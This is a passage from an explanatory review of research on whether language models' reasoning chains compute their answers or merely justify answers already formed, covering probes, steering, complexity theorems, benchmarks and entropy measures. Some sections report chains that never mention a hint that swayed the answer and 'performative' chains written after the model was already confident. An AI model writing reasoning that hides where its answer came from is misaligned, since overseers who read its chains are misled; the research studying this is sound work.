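An answer could flip under these conditions even if the model had settled nothing in advance. When the researchers translated the probes' directions into words, they tended to find general concepts, such as "impossible" for Anachronisms. Constantly steering a model away from "impossible" could make it misjudge each fact as it writes it down, and those misjudgments could lead to the wrong answer. Steering could also change the answer tokens directly, which would explain the limes case, where the chain stayed correct and only the conclusion changed. Cox and colleagues acknowledge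 this second possibility and suggest switching the steering off before the model states its answer. A more direct test would steer only at the colon and check whether the effect persists when the model writes the chain without steering.

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model both while it processed the prompt and while it generated text. Qwen3-4B can respond with or without reasoning, so their results for this model allow a comparison of the two modes. If steering changed a decision made before the chain, it should work about as well without a chain. The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting.

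| Test and direction of the push | With a chain | Without a chain |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, towards calling a tool | 62 | 29 |
| When2Call, away from calling a tool | 49 | 18 |
| BFCL, towards calling a tool | 53 | 27 |
| BFCL, away from calling a tool | 26 | 20 |

Steering flipped more decisions when the model wrote a chain, about twice as many or more in three of the four rows. Part of steering's effect therefore seems to come through the chain, which gives it hundreds more tokens to act on.

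Steering can also fail to change an answer that a probe can read. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. The probe's AUC on Anachronisms was above 0.9, but steering along its direction flipped hardly any more answers than steering along random directions. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models rely more on what they have written in the chain.

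### A readable answer need not be a fixed one

Even if researchers can use a probe to read an answer before the chain begins, that answer is settled only if it would stay the same whatever the chain contained. They have to change the chain to test this.

Cox and colleagues ran two tests, using 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. In the first, they replaced the chain with three dots. In the second, GPT-5 made small edits to the model's own chain so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

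| Task | Probe's AUC | Answers changed by dots (%) | Answers changed by a misleading chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social Chemistry | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports Understanding | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

The probes predicted the answers to Anachronisms and Social Chemistry equally well, so their AUC did not indicate how often misleading chains would overturn those answers. The chains overturned most answers on Anachronisms for every model, but a minority on Social Chemistry.

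Cox and colleagues conclude that the answer forms before the chain but that the models hold it "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn it. The dots support them on most tasks, since a model that gives the same answer without a chain did not need the chain to reach it. But a defeasible answer is less fixed than a settled one. It survives ordinary sampling because the model's own chains usually agree with it, but a chain that went wrong could still change it. Other researchers have transplanted whole chains from one setting to another.

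On Logical Deduction, readability is also a poor guide to whether the chain is useful. Gemma 2 9B gained the most accuracy from writing a chain, rising from 65.4% to 89.6%, even though it had the highest AUC of the five models (0.878), which would suggest that its answers depended least on the chain. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest AUC and gained nothing. This pattern may arise because a more accurate model gives less erratic answers, so any clue to the right answer in the question also predicts the model's answer, even if the model needs the chain to reach it.

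A low probe AUC can also wrongly suggest that a model needs its chain. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B, the probe's AUC on this task was only about 0.7, but replacing the chain with dots changed none of the 50 answers. Either the activations held the answer in a form that the probe missed, or the models worked it out in the few tokens after the colon.

A probe may reach a moderately high AUC even if the model only leans toward an answer. Suppose that on half of the questions 80% of a model's chains end in yes, and on the other half 80% end in no. A probe that separates the two halves perfectly will have an AUC of 0.8, although one chain in five ends in the answer it did not predict. The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random chain ending in yes above a random chain ending in no. With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the yes chain comes from the first half and the no chain from the second,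 so the probe ranks them correctly. With probability 0.32 both come from the same half, where the probe is right half the time, which adds 0.16.

In self-consistency, all the chains sampled for one question start from the same prompt, and so from the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences. A probe at that point therefore makes the same prediction for every chain. If 24 chains end in yes and 16 in no, the activations before the chains cannot have fixed all 40 answers. At most they fixed the odds, and something during each chain decided its answer.

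The activations can also contain information about an option that the model does not choose. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a probe to identify which option a hint had pointed to. At the end of the chain, the probe was right more than 86% of the time for two of their three models, and its accuracy remained high when the model had rejected the hint. Han and colleagues tested the effect of changing the activations. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a candidate in its chain, they swapped in activations from a point where it was about to name a different one. The next candidate it named changed in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. This test was exploratory, and the model could still correct itself later in the chain.

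In their task, a synthetic puzzle with several candidates, the same model was right 98.7% of the time after writing a chain. A probe on the prompt identified the model's final answer 17.8% of the time, no better than guessing. A different probe might have done better, but this result doesn't support the idea that the answer was present before the chain.

A model's prior belief may also affect its answer by shaping the chain. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured how strongly three small models favoured an option when answering directly, then compared this with the chains and answers the models produced when asked to reason. Their main analysis used Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When the model strongly favoured an option, it wrote shorter chains that more often supported that option, and it was more likely to stay right or stay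 wrong. When its preference was weak, its answers changed more often.

Wan and colleagues then asked four stronger language models which answer each chain supported, to tell whether an error arose in writing the chain or in drawing the answer from it. The more confidently wrong Mistral-7B was at the outset, the more its errors came from the chain itself. The chain supported a wrong answer, and the model usually gave that answer. In such cases the chain does lead to the answer, but the model's first belief influences what the chain contains. Sampling more chains will not remove the error if they share that bias.

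## The case that it depends on the task and the model

Writing a chain made PaLM-540B much better at school arithmetic but worse at judging whether a sentence is positive. Probes could also predict small models' answers before the chain began, far more accurately on some tasks than on others. Each of the two earlier views may be right about some questions. According to the third view, a chain helps compute the answer when the model cannot reach it in a single forward pass, and contributes little when it can. A vote over 40 chains would then combine 40 calculations on an arithmetic problem, but mostly count repeats of one settled answer on a recall question.

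### What one forward pass can do

A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the text so far and produces probabilities for the next token. The text goes through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. A layer can do many operations in parallel, but an operation that needs another's result must happen in a later layer. After the last layer, the model produces a token, which becomes part of the input to the first layer in the next pass. Writing tokens is the only way to get a result from the upper layers back to the lower ones.

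Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put an upper limit on the sequential work a model can do between two tokens. They counted the longest sequence of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, in which each needs the result of the one before. At the longest input the models accept, the limit is 4,490 operations for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a similar measure closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years.

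These limits are measured in arithmetic operations inside the network. They don't show how many steps of a word problem a model can do in one pass.

### What the theorems prove

Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times, and a network has to work out where one of them ends up. Combining the shuffles in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, is faster than applying them one at a time, but the number of rounds still grows with the number of shuffles. A network with a fixed number of layers will apparently run out of layers if there are enough shuffles. If it can write down the order of the cups after each shuffle, each pass only has to apply one more shuffle.

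In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it may write before answering. The first row of the table comes from earlier research.

| Tokens before the answer, for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
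| In proportion to log n | At most those that a computer can solve with memory in proportion to log n |
| In proportion to n | At least all those that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cup problem belongs in the third row, because five cups have only 120 possible orders. A very short chain adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help solve. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve problems they could not solve with fewer.

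The theorem about logic gates that Zhou cites in the Stanford lecture comes from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In the proof, the model writes the output of one gate at each step and looks up earlier outputs when it needs them. This also explains why Jason Wei and colleagues found that a model did no better when it wrote a row of dots than when it answered directly, since dots take up space but carry no intermediate results.

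Li and colleagues then trained small transformers on the cup problem, written as lists of numbers. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. With a chain, even shallow networks learned the task. A chain also gives the network more to learn from, so the researchers trained other networks to predict the intermediate results without writing them down first. These did not solve the task well, so the extra training information cannot explain the difference.

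The theorems are much less informative about ordinary benchmarks. They concern inputs that grow without limit while the network stays the same, whereas a school arithmetic question needs only a few steps and a large model has dozens of layers. They also rely on unproved conjectures that certain classes of problems differ. Finally, they concern solving every case exactly, while a model can score well on a benchmark through memory and shortcuts.

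Merrill and Sabharwal add that their theorems about what a chain makes possible don't show that a model can learn to use one. The theorems also don't show what happens when a model writes a chain it doesn't need. The model may ignore the chain or follow it, as models often did with misleading chains on Anachronisms.

### Which tasks gain from a chain

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chains and direct answers from 110 papers. Chains raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain and 56.1% without one.

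"To CoT or not to CoT?" found the same pattern in its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from reasoning chains came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The paper also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Chains helped mainly with carrying it out, as one would expect if their main use is to hold intermediate results.

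Exceptions included MuSiQue, where chains gave no overall gain although its questions require the model to combine several facts. The experiments also used greedy decoding, so they measured the benefit of a single chain, not of a vote. Chains may still help compute the answer on a task where a single chain gives no gain, as seemed to be the case for PaLM-540B on ANLI-R1.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) used complexity theory to predict the gains from reasoning chains. It classed the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH as inherently serial, and the general-knowledge questions of MMLU and the science questions of ARC-Challenge as solvable in parallel. Across three models, chains added about 60 points on each mathematics set, but only 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-Challenge. The paper also predicted that chains would do harm on the parallel tasks, but this prediction was wrong.

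These labels apply only loosely, because complexity classes describe problems with inputs of any length, and GSM8K is a finite list of short questions. One of the models, Qwen-7B, answered 23.1% of them correctly without a chain, so some didn't require one. The effect of a chain also depended on the model. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it ranged from a loss of 28.7 points for Qwen-7B to a gain of 23.2 for another model.

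### Measuring strong models without a chain

Many recent models let users switch thinking off, which seems to make comparison easy. *ActuBench* (2026) compared six pairs of models, with thinking on and off, on multiple-choice actuarial questions. Thinking added about 3.5 points on average, though Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85% to 98%.

However, a model can still write out a chain of reasoning with thinking switched off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking off still wrote at least one explicit reasoning step in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended mathematics questions. The comparison in *ActuBench* may therefore understate how much the models gained from reasoning in text.

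Lei and colleagues also tried a stricter method, in which they began the model's reply with "The answer is" and an open box so that it had to continue with the answer. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three Qwen3 models.

| Questions | Thinking off | Reply starts with the answer | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9 | 74.7 | 9.2 |
| Multiple choice | 77.7 | 59.9 | 17.8 |
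| Open-ended mathematics | 83.8 | 32.8 | 51.0 |

The largest loss is on the mathematics questions, as the third view predicts. But guessing gives 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions and almost none on open-ended ones, so accuracy has less room to fall on yes-or-no questions. The method can also underestimate or overestimate accuracy without the chain. Some replies left the box empty or unclosed, so the model may have missed questions it could have answered. Others contained reasoning inside the box, so the method didn't always remove the chain.

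To separate the effect of format from that of content, Lei and colleagues rewrote the same mathematics questions in all three formats and gave them to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. It wrote explicit reasoning for 37% of the yes-or-no versions, 87% of the multiple-choice versions and 90% of the open-ended ones. Whether a question needs a chain can therefore depend on its format. For example, checking whether a rectangle's area is 50 seems to need less written work than finding the area.

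### Watching the answer form on easy and hard questions

Accuracy shows whether a chain helps, but not when the answer forms. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. All the questions had four options. At points along each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

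- A probe combined the activations from all the tokens so far. Simpler probes that read a single token did little better than guessing.
- Forced answering cut the chain short and made the model choose an option at once.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the chain so far and reported which option it had settled on, if any.

Boppana and colleagues call a chain performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together.

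To quantify this, the researchers plotted each method's accuracy against the fraction of the chain completed, smoothed the curves and compared their slopes. Their performativity measure is the average difference between the reader's slope and the slope for the probe or for forced answering. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over the chain and the reader's from 0.45 to 0.97, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.52, and the measure is 0.42. A value near zero means the two accuracies rise at about the same rate.

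| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answering compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The probes were trained on MMLU questions, which might have put them at a disadvantage on GPQA-Diamond. But forced answering needs no training and shows the same pattern, so this is unlikely to be the main reason for the contrast between easy and hard questions. The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose score on the hard questions is more than half its score on the easy ones.

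Because the measure compares slopes, it ignores constant gaps. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the reader throughout would score zero, even though the chain would not show what the model had settled on. The measure also depends on how readily the reader names an answer.

Questions within a benchmark differ too. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe assigned more than 90% confidence to the final answer before the chain began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Another MMLU question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer for Python 2, and switched after the chain noted the difference between the versions.

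Even on hard questions, models often don't need the whole chain. When R1 was stopped on GPQA-Diamond as soon as the probe was 80% confident, using the probe's answer kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) likewise found that three smaller models settled on their answers, on average, closer to the middle of the chain than the end.

### Backtracking

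Reasoning models often write that they should reconsider, or that they have just noticed something. If these phrases were only a habit of style, they should be equally common whether or not the model is already confident. Boppana and colleagues tested this on 522 of R1's MMLU chains. In 215 of them, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These chains had 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others.

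The researchers conclude that such turns reflect real uncertainty, and they write in their abstract that the turns appear "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The rates support a weaker claim, because the most confident chains still had a turn about once every 50 steps, a little under half the rate of the other chains.

It is also unclear whether models reconsider in their text before or after the probe's prediction shifts. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider soon after a shift as at other times, but this was not true on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before the shifts. The results changed substantially with the size of the shift and the number of steps that counted as "soon". Reconsidering in the text may therefore cause a change of answer in one model but express a change that has already happened in another.

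### The same question in different models

Boppana and colleagues also compared R1 with four existing smaller models that had been distilled from it, meaning they were trained to imitate its chains. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could predict R1's answers early in the chain. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. They suggest that larger models have more knowledge stored in their weights and need less written reasoning to answer the same question.

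Size may not be the only cause. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results, and R1 differs from all four in its training as well as its size. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested models that were closer in size. Their distilled models changed their first answer after writing a chain in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason.

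Their accuracy figures help explain the difference. The table shows three Qwen models with 32 billion parameters each. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy without a chain, then with one. CSQA tests common sense, and the LSAT is the admission test for American law schools.

| Task | Instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5) | Reinforcement learning (Qwen3) | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 87 → 86 | 85 → 84 | 19 → 86 |
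| LSAT, reading comprehension | 87 → 82 | 86 → 89 | 86 → 86 |
| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 34 → 36 | 32 → 89 | 37 → 80 |
| GPQA | 36 → 47 | 42 → 63 | 38 → 61 |

CSQA questions have five options, so the distilled model did no better than guessing without a chain. The two other models of the same size answered more than 80% of these questions correctly without one, and the distilled model scored 86% on reading comprehension, so the number of layers is very unlikely to have held it back on CSQA. More likely, distillation had made it rely on writing a chain before answering, or the prompt for an immediate answer failed with this model. Much of the 65% may therefore come from chains that replaced a guess with the model's first real answer.

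*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Kimi-K2.5 got only 3% right when it had to label text as positive or negative without reasoning. The paper concludes that the model cannot function without a chain, based partly on tests of several prompts meant to rule out a problem with the output format. But random labels would be right about half the time, so a score of 3% means the model almost never gave a usable answer or nearly always gave the opposite one. A lack of serial steps does not explain either failure.

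On the same analytical reasoning questions, a chain added 57 points for the model trained by reinforcement learning but only two for the instruction-tuned one. Neither model did well without a chain, so the instruction-tuned model apparently needed one too but couldn't write one good enough to help much.

### Confidence curves and honest explanations

A model that keeps its first answer may still have used the chain, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues also plotted the probability of the final answer after each step. This curve should be flat and high if the chain only justifies a settled answer, and should rise if the chain produces the answer.

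For instruction-tuned models the curves were mostly flat, except on harder tasks such as GPQA. For distilled models they rose, often sharply at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models needed the entire chain, but it could also be that the last step often states the conclusion and the model only has to copy it. Of the two models trained by reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B often had flat curves, while QwQ-32B's curves moved even when its answer stayed the same.

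The models also differed in how uncertain they were before the chain began. On CSQA, average uncertainty was 0.59 for the distilled models, 0.14 for instruction-tuned models and 0.13 for those trained by reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0 means certainty and 1 means that all options are equally likely.

In the experiments with hints, whether a chain cited the hint did not show whether the chain influenced the answer. Models also differed widely in how often their chains cited the hint. In one test on CSQA, a tag in the prompt marked a random option as correct. When QwQ-32B switched to that option, its chain cited the tag in about 72% of cases, after a correction for chance switches. The figure for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model was about 2%.

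Whether a reasoning chain influences the answer is a separate question from whether it honestly reports where the answer came from. A hint can bias a model towards an option, and the model can then write an argument that makes the option more probable with every step but never mentions the hint. Another model may adopt the hinted answer as soon as it reads the prompt and then truthfully write that it followed the hint, in which case the chain is honest but doesn't influence the answer.

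### What "hard" has to mean

The third view is often stated as "chains matter on hard questions". This is circular if a question counts as hard because a chain helped with it. By that definition, LSAT analytical reasoning would be easy for the instruction-tuned model and hard for the one trained by reinforcement learning, although the two models scored almost the same without a chain (34% and 32%).

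Low accuracy is also a poor definition, because a model can fail for lack of knowledge, which more steps may not supply. Lei and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, scored 91.3% on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU and wrote explicit reasoning for 59.7% of them. It scored lower on the humanities questions, at 71.6%, yet wrote explicit reasoning for only 4.1% of them.

Sprague and colleagues avoid circularity by calling a question symbolic if it fits a natural and widely accepted formal system, such as arithmetic or logic. Anyone can judge this before a model answers. Their equals-sign test is less independent, because the sign may appear only in the response, and a model that calculates in its chain is likely to write one. In the study by Boppana and colleagues, the difficulty of GPQA-Diamond doesn't depend on how the two models behaved. But the benchmarks also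 differ in subject matter. The researchers offer the contrast between recall and multi-step reasoning as a likely explanation, though they didn't vary the number of steps.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) varies the number of steps a problem requires. In its puzzles, several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model sees the end of one path and has to name the first point on that path. The length and shape of the paths don't reveal the answer, so the model has to trace the connections, and each extra point adds a step. The researchers set the difficulty when they build the puzzle, before any model has tried it.

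Without a reasoning chain, GPT-5.4 beat guessing on puzzles of up to five steps, or seven when the prompt included solved examples. GPT-4o reached four without examples, so the far more capable GPT-5.4 gained only one step. These limits are generous because a model passed if it reliably beat chance at any of the several path counts tested. Models that learned to write out the path backwards solved 20-step puzzles, the longest tested, after only 20 rounds of training updates.

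This is the clearest support for the third view, though only on one kind of puzzle. It also shows that the limit doesn't depend only on the number of layers. Models that Xu and colleagues trained only on puzzles of six or more steps never did better than chance, but GPT-4o, after training on five-step puzzles, beat chance on puzzles of up to eight or nine steps. In earlier research by others, small transformers trained on a mix of short and long searches learned to do at least 15 steps in a single pass. What a model can answer without a chain therefore depends on how it was trained, and one model can need a chain for a question that another of the same depth answers without one.

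## What agreement and disagreement between chains can show

Vote counts alone don't show whether a model settled its answer in advance or worked it out in the chain. If a model gives the same answer to a question 40 times, it may still have needed its chain each time. A 24 to 16 split doesn't show that the chains were working out the answer, because chains with no useful reasoning in them can also split the vote.

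### What a difference between answers proves

All 40 chains start from the same prompt and activations, so if two end in different answers, at least one sampled token must have affected the answer.

That token could be part of a calculation, but it could also belong to an opening phrase, like "She makes" in the egg problem, or be the first token of the answer. In that last case, the chain did not contribute to the difference.

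The small numerical shifts between runs are a partial exception. They occur because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), such a change can alter which token ranks first when the top two scores are almost equal. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that the outputs of commercial services vary even at temperature zero. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), greedy decoding gave different outputs on different types and numbers of graphics processors, and more precise 32-bit arithmetic almost removed the variation. Repeating a question at temperature zero gives a rough estimate of this noise.

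### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. For question q and answer A, it is

H(A | q) = −Σₐ p(a | q) · log₂ p(a | q)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when every chain gives the same answer, 1 when the chains split evenly between two answers, and 2 when they split evenly among four. A 24 to 16 split, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, has an entropy of 0.97 bits.

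Now suppose someone keeps one finished chain r and samples only the answer, over and over. The entropy of those answers is the uncertainty that remains once the chain is known. Its average over all chains R, weighted by their probabilities, is the conditional entropy H(A | R, q). The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information between chain and answer, I(A; R | q), which measures how much knowing the chain reduces uncertainty about the answer. Rearranged, this gives

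H(A | q) = I(A; R | q) + H(A | R, q)

The total variation in the answers is the part that goes with differences between chains plus the part that arises after the chain.

The two imaginary models of the egg problem, which both split their votes 60 to 40, are the extreme cases. In the model whose chains determine its answers, all 0.97 bits of answer entropy are mutual information between chain and answer. In the model whose answers don't depend on its chains, the mutual information is zero and all 0.97 bits arise after the chain.

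Counting votes cannot separate the two terms. Long chains almost never repeat word for word, so each of the 40 chains appears once, with one answer. Every chain therefore seems to determine its answer perfectly, even for the model that ignores its chains. Researchers have to sample several answers from the same chain to estimate the last term.

### Why the last term is usually small

A chain normally ends by stating its conclusion. Once a model has written "so she makes $18 a day", it will almost always give $18 as its answer, so H(A | R, q) is close to zero.

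In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested how strongly a chain's stated conclusion controls a model's answer. Models received GSM8K questions with chains whose reasoning was correct but whose last line gave a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and about 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. Larger models may therefore rely less on the last line. But in a model's own chain the steps and the conclusion usually agree, so the answer is nearly certain whichever the model relies on.

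Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, fed chains back to the small models that had written them and asked for the answer. With only the boxed final answer deleted, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 75.5% of GSM8K questions right. When the researchers also deleted the last sentence and every other mention of the correct answer, it got 41.2%. Some of the drop may have come from deleting real working, but much of the original score apparently came from copying the answer from the text that remained.

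One apparent exception is *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which let reasoning models finish their chains on mathematics problems, then asked for the answer again with the fixed words "The final answer is". The new answer matched the original for 87.6% of the correct chains but only 24.7% of the incorrect ones.

Most of these mismatches probably don't come from random draws. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the answers matched 77% of the time when the model decoded both greedily, only slightly more than the 75% when it sampled the original. The new wording before the answer may have changed the answer, or the model may have failed to give a readable one. H(A | R, q) keeps that wording fixed, so it could be much smaller than the mismatches suggest. Still, some incorrect chains may never have reached a clear conclusion.

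When the last term is close to zero, the mutual information almost equals the entropy of the votes, so computing it gives no information beyond the vote counts. A "chain" consisting only of "The answer is $18" would share as much information with the answer as a page of correct working.

### Four questions and two vote counts

Four invented cases show how little a reader can infer from the vote count. In each, a model writes 40 chains and gives the answer stated at the end.

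- **A long multiplication.** Asked for 4,817 × 362, the model writes out the partial products, adds them and gets 1,743,754 every time. Without a chain, it answers 1,741,354, which is wrong.
- **A recalled fact.** Asked for the capital of Australia, it writes a few sentences about Sydney and Melbourne and answers Canberra every time. It also answers Canberra without a chain.
- **A bill.** Asked for the cost of 17 tickets at $24 each plus a $38 fee, it always gets $408 for the tickets. In 24 chains it correctly adds the fee and gets $446. In 16 it forgets to carry a one and gets $436.
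- **A matter of definition.** Asked whether a hot dog is a sandwich, it opens with "yes" 24 times and "no" 16 times, more or less at random, and spends the rest of the chain defending that word.

| Question | Votes | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 40 to 0 | 0 | 0 | Written partial products |
| Capital | 40 to 0 | 0 | 0 | Memory |
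| Bill | 24 to 16 | 0.97 | 0.97 | Written arithmetic |
| Hot dog | 24 to 16 | 0.97 | 0.97 | The first word |

The multiplication has zero mutual information between chain and answer, although the model could not do it without the chain. Mutual information, like correlation, depends on variation, and here every chain leads to the correct answer, so knowing which one the model wrote doesn't help predict the answer. The hot dog chains have high mutual information because they contain the word that decides the answer, although the argument after that word changes nothing.

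Forty matching votes don't prove that the entropy is zero. An alternative answer with a 7% share would be missing from 40 samples about one time in 20.

### The no-chain answer

Asking the model to answer without a chain can show whether the chain made a difference. The model gets 4,817 × 362 wrong when it has to answer at once, so writing the chain must have made a difference there. It names Canberra as Australia's capital with or without a chain, so it didn't need one for that question.

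A wrong answer given without a chain is good evidence only if the model can handle being asked to answer immediately. The distilled model that did no better than guessing on commonsense questions probably could not. Asking a model some very easy questions in the same format would help detect this problem.

If a model gives the same answer with and without a chain, that doesn't prove the chain didn't affect the answer. On a yes-or-no question, a guess matches half the time. More importantly, a model may have two ways to reach an answer. It might be able to work out 17 × 24 in a single forward pass, but when it writes "340 + 68", it may add those two numbers instead. Both methods give 408, and only changing the written numbers would show which one the model used. Gemma 2 9B, for example, did not need a chain on Anachronisms but often followed a misleading one.

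Garcia recommends measuring a model's accuracy without a chain before damaging the chain to see which steps matter. If the model can answer from the question alone, its answer may stay the same after the damage for that reason, and the test would not show how it uses an intact chain.

### The point at which the answer is fixed

The answer a model gives without a chain doesn't reliably distinguish the bill case from the hot dog case, because it could match the majority answer on both or on neither. The two cases differ in where in the chain the answer becomes fixed.

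Prefix resampling can find this point. If someone keeps a bill chain up to "$408 for the tickets" and generates 40 new continuations, they will still split about 24 to 16. They become unanimous only once the last sum is on the page. For the hot dog, they are unanimous after the first word. In terms of information, the total is a sum over the steps of the chain:

I(A; R | q) = I(A; R₁ | q) + I(A; R₂ | q, R₁) + I(A; R₃ | q, R₁, R₂) + …

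Each term is the information a new step adds to the steps before it. Both totals are 0.97 bits, but all the information comes from the first word for the hot dog and from the final addition for the bill.

Late fixation does not prove that a chain calculated its answer, however, because the chain could list reasons on both sides and then end with a side chosen at random. When fixation is early, the remaining text can still be useful. In the egg problem, a chain that starts by multiplying the wrong number of eggs may be certain to end in $14, but the model still has to do the multiplication.

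Forced answering helps here because it measures what the model can already answer, whereas prefix resampling measures where the chain will end up. The two differ most for the long multiplication. Continuations sampled before the model has written anything all reach the same answer, but forced answers stay wrong until the chain contains enough of the partial products. For the capital, both methods give Canberra from the start.

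Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, used forced answers to decide when a reasoning model could stop. After each block of reasoning, they made the model answer 128 times and recorded how often it was right. Accuracy often levelled off early, sometimes within the first 10% to 20% of the token limit. To use less compute, they also tried inserting the marker that ends the reasoning and measuring only the entropy of the next token. This entropy fell and then levelled off at about the same time as accuracy. Stopping at that point saved 12% to 22% of the tokens on MATH-500 and AIME-2025, a set of competition problems, without losing accuracy.

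The signal worked even when the entropy came from a local 4-billion-parameter model reading Claude 3.7's chains. The small model had no access to Claude's activations, so the text alone was enough to decide when to stop. This makes the method practical, but it also means the measurement reflects what a reader can learn from the chain, which may differ from what Claude used.

### Varied wording and varied answers

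The variety among chains may not show how much the answer is still open. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared two kinds of entropy on mathematics problems, using 32 responses to each problem. Token entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token, and answer entropy is the spread of the final answers. The table shows two models before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Accuracy (%) |
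|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5 → 65.4 |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0 → 61.3 |

Both models became less predictable word by word, while their answers became more alike. In three other models, entropy fell both word by word and across answers. A model can therefore word its reasoning in many ways and still reach the same number, so 40 chains that look different may not be 40 different attempts at the problem.

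Papamichalis and Ruane explain part of the gap by dividing the uncertainty about each token. A model that writes "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12" has chosen to use a connecting word, chosen "Wait" in particular, and chosen 12 as the total. If s is the probability that the next token is a connecting word or formatting, the token's entropy is

H(token) = H(s) + s · H(which connective) + (1 − s) · H(which content)

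where H(s) is the uncertainty about whether a connective comes next. When the model distilled from R1 processed worked solutions to GSM8K problems, only about 60% of its average token entropy concerned content.

In the same model, knowing the connective gave 1.16 bits of information about the first content token after it, so "wait" and "thus" tended to lead to different continuations. The researchers also prove an upper limit on answer entropy, which depends on the total uncertainty about content and about when connectives appear, plus any effect that the choice of connective has on later content. If all of these are small, the answers cannot vary much, but even very uncertain text can lead to one answer.

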